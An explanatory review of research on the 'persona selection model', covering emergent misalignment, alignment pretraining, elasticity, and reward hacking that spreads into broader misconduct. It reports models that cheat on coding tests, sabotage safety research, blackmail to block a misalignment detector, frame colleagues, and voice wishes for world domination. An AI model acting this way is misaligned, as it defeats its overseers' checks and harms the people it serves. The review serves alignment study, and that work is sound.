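The main evidence for the persona selection model comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) tuned a model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The tuned model also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, which have no obvious connection with writing insecure code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to the persona selection model, someone who slips security flaws into another person's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

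In a similar experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example stating that the United States has 38 states.

The context of the training examples matters too. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same replies no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This is hard to explain from the code alone, because the code is the same with either prompt. Adding such requests to the training prompts is called *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

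Some of the evidence comes from ordinary behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Human writers make such claims all the time, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to reward them.

A third example is less convincing. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AI in fiction. Because the opening had already established that there was a secret goal, the result mainly shows that the model drew on fiction for a plausible one.

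### Characters in the activations

Researchers have also found signs of personas inside the network. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled the bad behaviour more strongly than any other. The model behaved worse when researchers strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the tuning had apparently strengthened something the model already used to represent villains.

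*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' activations with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful and professional human characters. The same direction exists in the base models. In long conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end while coding or writing, but drifted away from it when a simulated user talked through emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness, even though the user was not trying to trick the model. Post-training therefore seems to set a default character that an ordinary conversation can still change.

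Tuning gives a model some features that it did not have after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which these new features were a small share of the total, under 1% in one case, and were often connected with refusals or questions about the model's emotions. They add that current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

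### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model* objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers with no bad intentions. If Betley and colleagues' model had stayed harmless, supporters of the theory could have said they expected that too. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance, not explanations fitted afterwards.

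One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data are too blatant to look like accidents, and estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user of a computer full access to a file without being asked to. The author also argued that the theory only requires malicious behaviour to become more common than it was before the tuning, not that most people who write insecure code are malicious.

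The formula partly supports this reply. Suppose a careless programmer puts a flaw into one in five short pieces of code, and a malicious one puts a flaw into every piece. Each flawed example multiplies the odds that the author is malicious rather than careless by five, and ten examples multiply them by about ten million. Even if careless programmers are far more common, a malicious author soon becomes the more likely explanation.

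But the same calculation predicts the direction of the change better than its size. After many flawed examples, the model should be almost certain that the Assistant is malicious, yet the author notes that broadly malicious replies remain quite rare in these models. Perhaps a malicious character would usually hide its intentions, or perhaps the model learns in part that the bad behaviour is specific to coding tasks.

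### Pretraining with good and bad examples of AI

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, changing what the training text says about AI should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in its text about AI. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. They wanted to measure the *alignment prior*, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt asks it to act as an AI assistant.

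The first of the four models learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most writing about AI, along with text about other sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data in total. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

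The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources and the other 1,503 from textbook material. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

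| Writing about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the questions without matching documents. The bad examples had a small effect, limited to the questions with matching documents. The model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 45% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from random guessing, so its score is weak evidence of a general tendency to misbehave. The drop to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, although Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

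### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same instruction tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training, on 270,000 pairs of replies. Both sets included safety examples. The team tested the resulting models with and without a *system prompt*, a text that the developer puts before the conversation. Here it was a request for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The later training did not erase the difference between the models, since with the system prompt the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

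Two results fit the theory less well. The model trained with bad examples ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, some of the harm lasted through post-training, so this explanation can't cover every case.

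Post-training also raised the best model's rate of misaligned choices without the system prompt, from 9% to about 13%. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. This mismatch also makes the study a poor comparison of pretraining and post-training, because safety examples about deception and power-seeking might have improved the model trained on ordinary text much more.

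The good examples still helped when the team added them only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The rate after post-training was then 15%. A base model's apparent character may therefore depend on a fairly small amount of text from late in training. On seven tests of general ability, the models trained with good examples averaged 2 to 4 points lower than the one trained on ordinary text.

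### Choosing an answer and acting on it

A multiple-choice question shows which of two described actions a model expects an AI assistant to take. In real work, the model would first have to notice that it had a choice, and it might then need many steps to carry out a bad plan. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure inclinations rather than the ability to act on them. Since the documents describe AI systems making the right choice in similar situations, a low score may partly reflect what the model learned about AI in general.

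OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger scale. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 good documents, one on 230,000 bad ones and one on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, which included RLVR but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences.

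This order did not hold in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents had similar results. On the other two, the model trained on good documents did better on a test of blackmail, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models had to act over several steps, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may help by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

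A model's stated values can also stay the same while its behavior changes. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI system chooses ships for trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

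The team then repeated the last stage after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that put profit above the charter. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

Earlier documents seem to matter most when the later examples fit more than one motive. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how they should behave. Baines and colleagues' models showed the same result when the tuning examples were ambiguous, but a few examples favouring the other motive had more influence than the millions of tokens before them.

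### Returning to pretrained tendencies

Pretraining might also matter if tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency *elasticity* in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. To test it, they saved Llama models at three points during instruction tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies and later versions on earlier versions' replies. The later version had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on one set of instructions, the loss was 0.159 for the later version and 0.202 for the earlier one.

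Some of these differences were tiny. The loss depends on how varied the replies are as well as how far the model has to move, so a lower loss doesn't prove that going backwards was easier.

In a second, more direct experiment, the team tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models first tuned on the most positive or safe examples lost that behaviour fastest. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models had returned close to their pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

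Each of these models reverted only after someone trained it on opposing examples, and such training would move a model away from its recent tuning even if pretraining had no lasting influence. The experiment shows that a small amount of further training can undo alignment, but it doesn't explain why.

Ji and colleagues explain the effect by comparing training data to springs joined end to end, where a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one. For each set of data $D_i$, they derive a relation of the form

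$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta \mathrm{KL}_i \approx \text{constant}$$

where $|D_i|$ is the amount of data and $\Delta \mathrm{KL}_i$ is how much further the model moves from that data when new training disturbs it. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance moves the model a thousand times further from the alignment data.

The derivation assumes that a model learns from all its data at once. Models are actually trained on data in sequence, and recent examples can have much more influence than their number suggests. Baines and colleagues' 164 conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier documents, a result the spring comparison does not predict. The amount of pretraining is therefore a poor guide to how firmly it fixes a model's character.

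### Cheating in training that spreads to other conduct

Reinforcement learning can also change an assistant's character unintentionally. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on a Claude model that learned reward hacking on coding tasks. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, it still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

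Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, obtained a similar result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After only 24 training steps, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

Jose and Stastny then tested the models in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague at a trading firm to gain more influence. Misaligned behaviour increased as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. If the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that never learned to cheat. Another team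 that repeated Anthropic's experiment found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the remedy may depend on the model or the details of training.

The persona explanation suggests that developers could prevent the problem by first giving the model a better opinion of cheating. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the model without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model behave worse in the blackmail scenario.

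In a further experiment, the documents linked reward hacking with ethical views not usually connected to it. Models that then learned to cheat also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but may fail to remove an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A model's statements about cheating did not reliably predict which of these would happen.

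Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models learned to cheat, known as reward hacking, when only 1% of their supervised training examples contained it, and that the behaviour came back during later reinforcement learning. A developer who sees cheating appear during reinforcement learning may therefore have to look for its cause in an earlier stage.

### What long reinforcement learning might change

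Marks and colleagues are unsure whether personas will keep explaining a model's behaviour as well as they do now if reinforcement learning keeps growing. Networks that start from random numbers can learn to play chess better than any person through reinforcement learning alone, with no characters from human text to draw on. Long enough training could in principle build similar goal-directed behaviour into a language model. They say they did not notice their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

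A model's written reasoning is one place to look for such a change. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the final answer. Supervised training on complete examples has the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

so it keeps the reasoning close to that of the examples. With RLVR, the reward $v(x,y)$ depends on the answer alone. If there is also no KL penalty, nothing in the objective directly favours reasoning in normal language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* describes the result in leading models as "language drift", which includes odd grammar, familiar words with new meanings and occasional passages that people can't read.

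Marks and colleagues' theory predicts readable reasoning only if the model treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts. If the reasoning drifts away from readable language, that suggests some of it has become a tool for reaching answers and no longer resembles what any human character would write. The Assistant's replies could still keep their character.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken values that a model learned from earlier documents. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, documents about the charter made a difference of 34% to the model's choices after supervised tuning, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In both cases, the training decisions were consistent with either motive. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they sometimes quoted the charter word for word but chose the more profitable option anyway.

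Reinforcement learning can also improve an assistant's conduct. In OpenAI's test of good and bad documents, results improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training had no safety component. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded helpful and honest conduct in realistic situations. They report improvements on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas that the training did not cover, which suggests that good conduct can spread from narrow training as cheating can. They also report that the gains lasted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

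Nobody knows whether this would continue with much more capable systems. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that it would not, because the pretraining text contains nothing written by a superintelligence. It argues that as training rewards reasoning no human could have written, the parts of the network that imitate human characters should contribute less to the rewarded answers, and new machinery should take over. It also argues that there is no reason to expect that machinery to preserve the Assistant's values.

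A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay argued instead that rewards for correct mathematics would build new mathematical skills and also strengthen familiar traits, such as diligence. In the commenter's view, the model would use the new skills for whatever goal the user had set, so bad aims would more likely come from a familiar character, such as the single-minded AI of science fiction. The two sides disagree about which parts of the network large amounts of reinforcement learning would strengthen, and experiments on current models can only partly settle that.

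### Telling a selected character from a new one

Choosing among existing characters and building something new can lead to the same replies. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might play Alice, a well-informed character who lies, or switch to Bob, whose denial is honest because his knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character lies, but the mechanism that switches between them still misleads the user.

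They call such a mechanism a *router*. It lies between two extremes. In one, the language model has alien goals of its own and only plays the part of the Assistant. People often picture this as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals at all. Giving the Assistant good values would be enough to align the whole system if the operating system picture is right, but not if there is a router or a shoggoth.

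One experiment found the Assistant's preferences in how a model continued a user's message. The user promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails, and the message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, with heads and tails swapped in half of them, it usually favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred. Its base model gave both results about the same probability.

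Post-training therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. A shoggoth with preferences like the Assistant's would explain this, but so would an operating system in which the Assistant's traits spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues accept that the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Examining the model's internal features may be more informative. If the features behind a new kind of misconduct already represented dishonest or cruel people in the base model, post-training probably selected an existing character. Post-training may have built something new if those features have no counterpart in the base model. A commenter on LessWrong proposed training a detector on cases where the Assistant lies, like Alice, and testing whether it also detects a switch to Bob. If the detector worked only for Alice, that would show that safety checks based on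 human-like deception can miss other kinds.

Researchers can also change what a model believes and see whether its behavior changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose using this method to measure whether a model is seeking reward. For example, one copy of a model might be made to believe that graders reward caution, and another that they reward speed. If each copy acts on its belief even when the user wants something else, the model is probably seeking reward. A model with a stable helpful character should behave much the same under both beliefs.

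The most direct test would be to apply the same flawed rewards to base models that had learned from different text about people and AI. If selection is the main process, the spread of misconduct should depend on that text. Jose and Stastny's invented link between cheating and ethical views suggests that it does. But Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. This may be because the documents were about AI, while the link between bad code and bad character comes from a much larger body of writing about people. They have released their models, so other researchers could try reinforcement learning on each version, although models this small may be too weak to show more elaborate misconduct.
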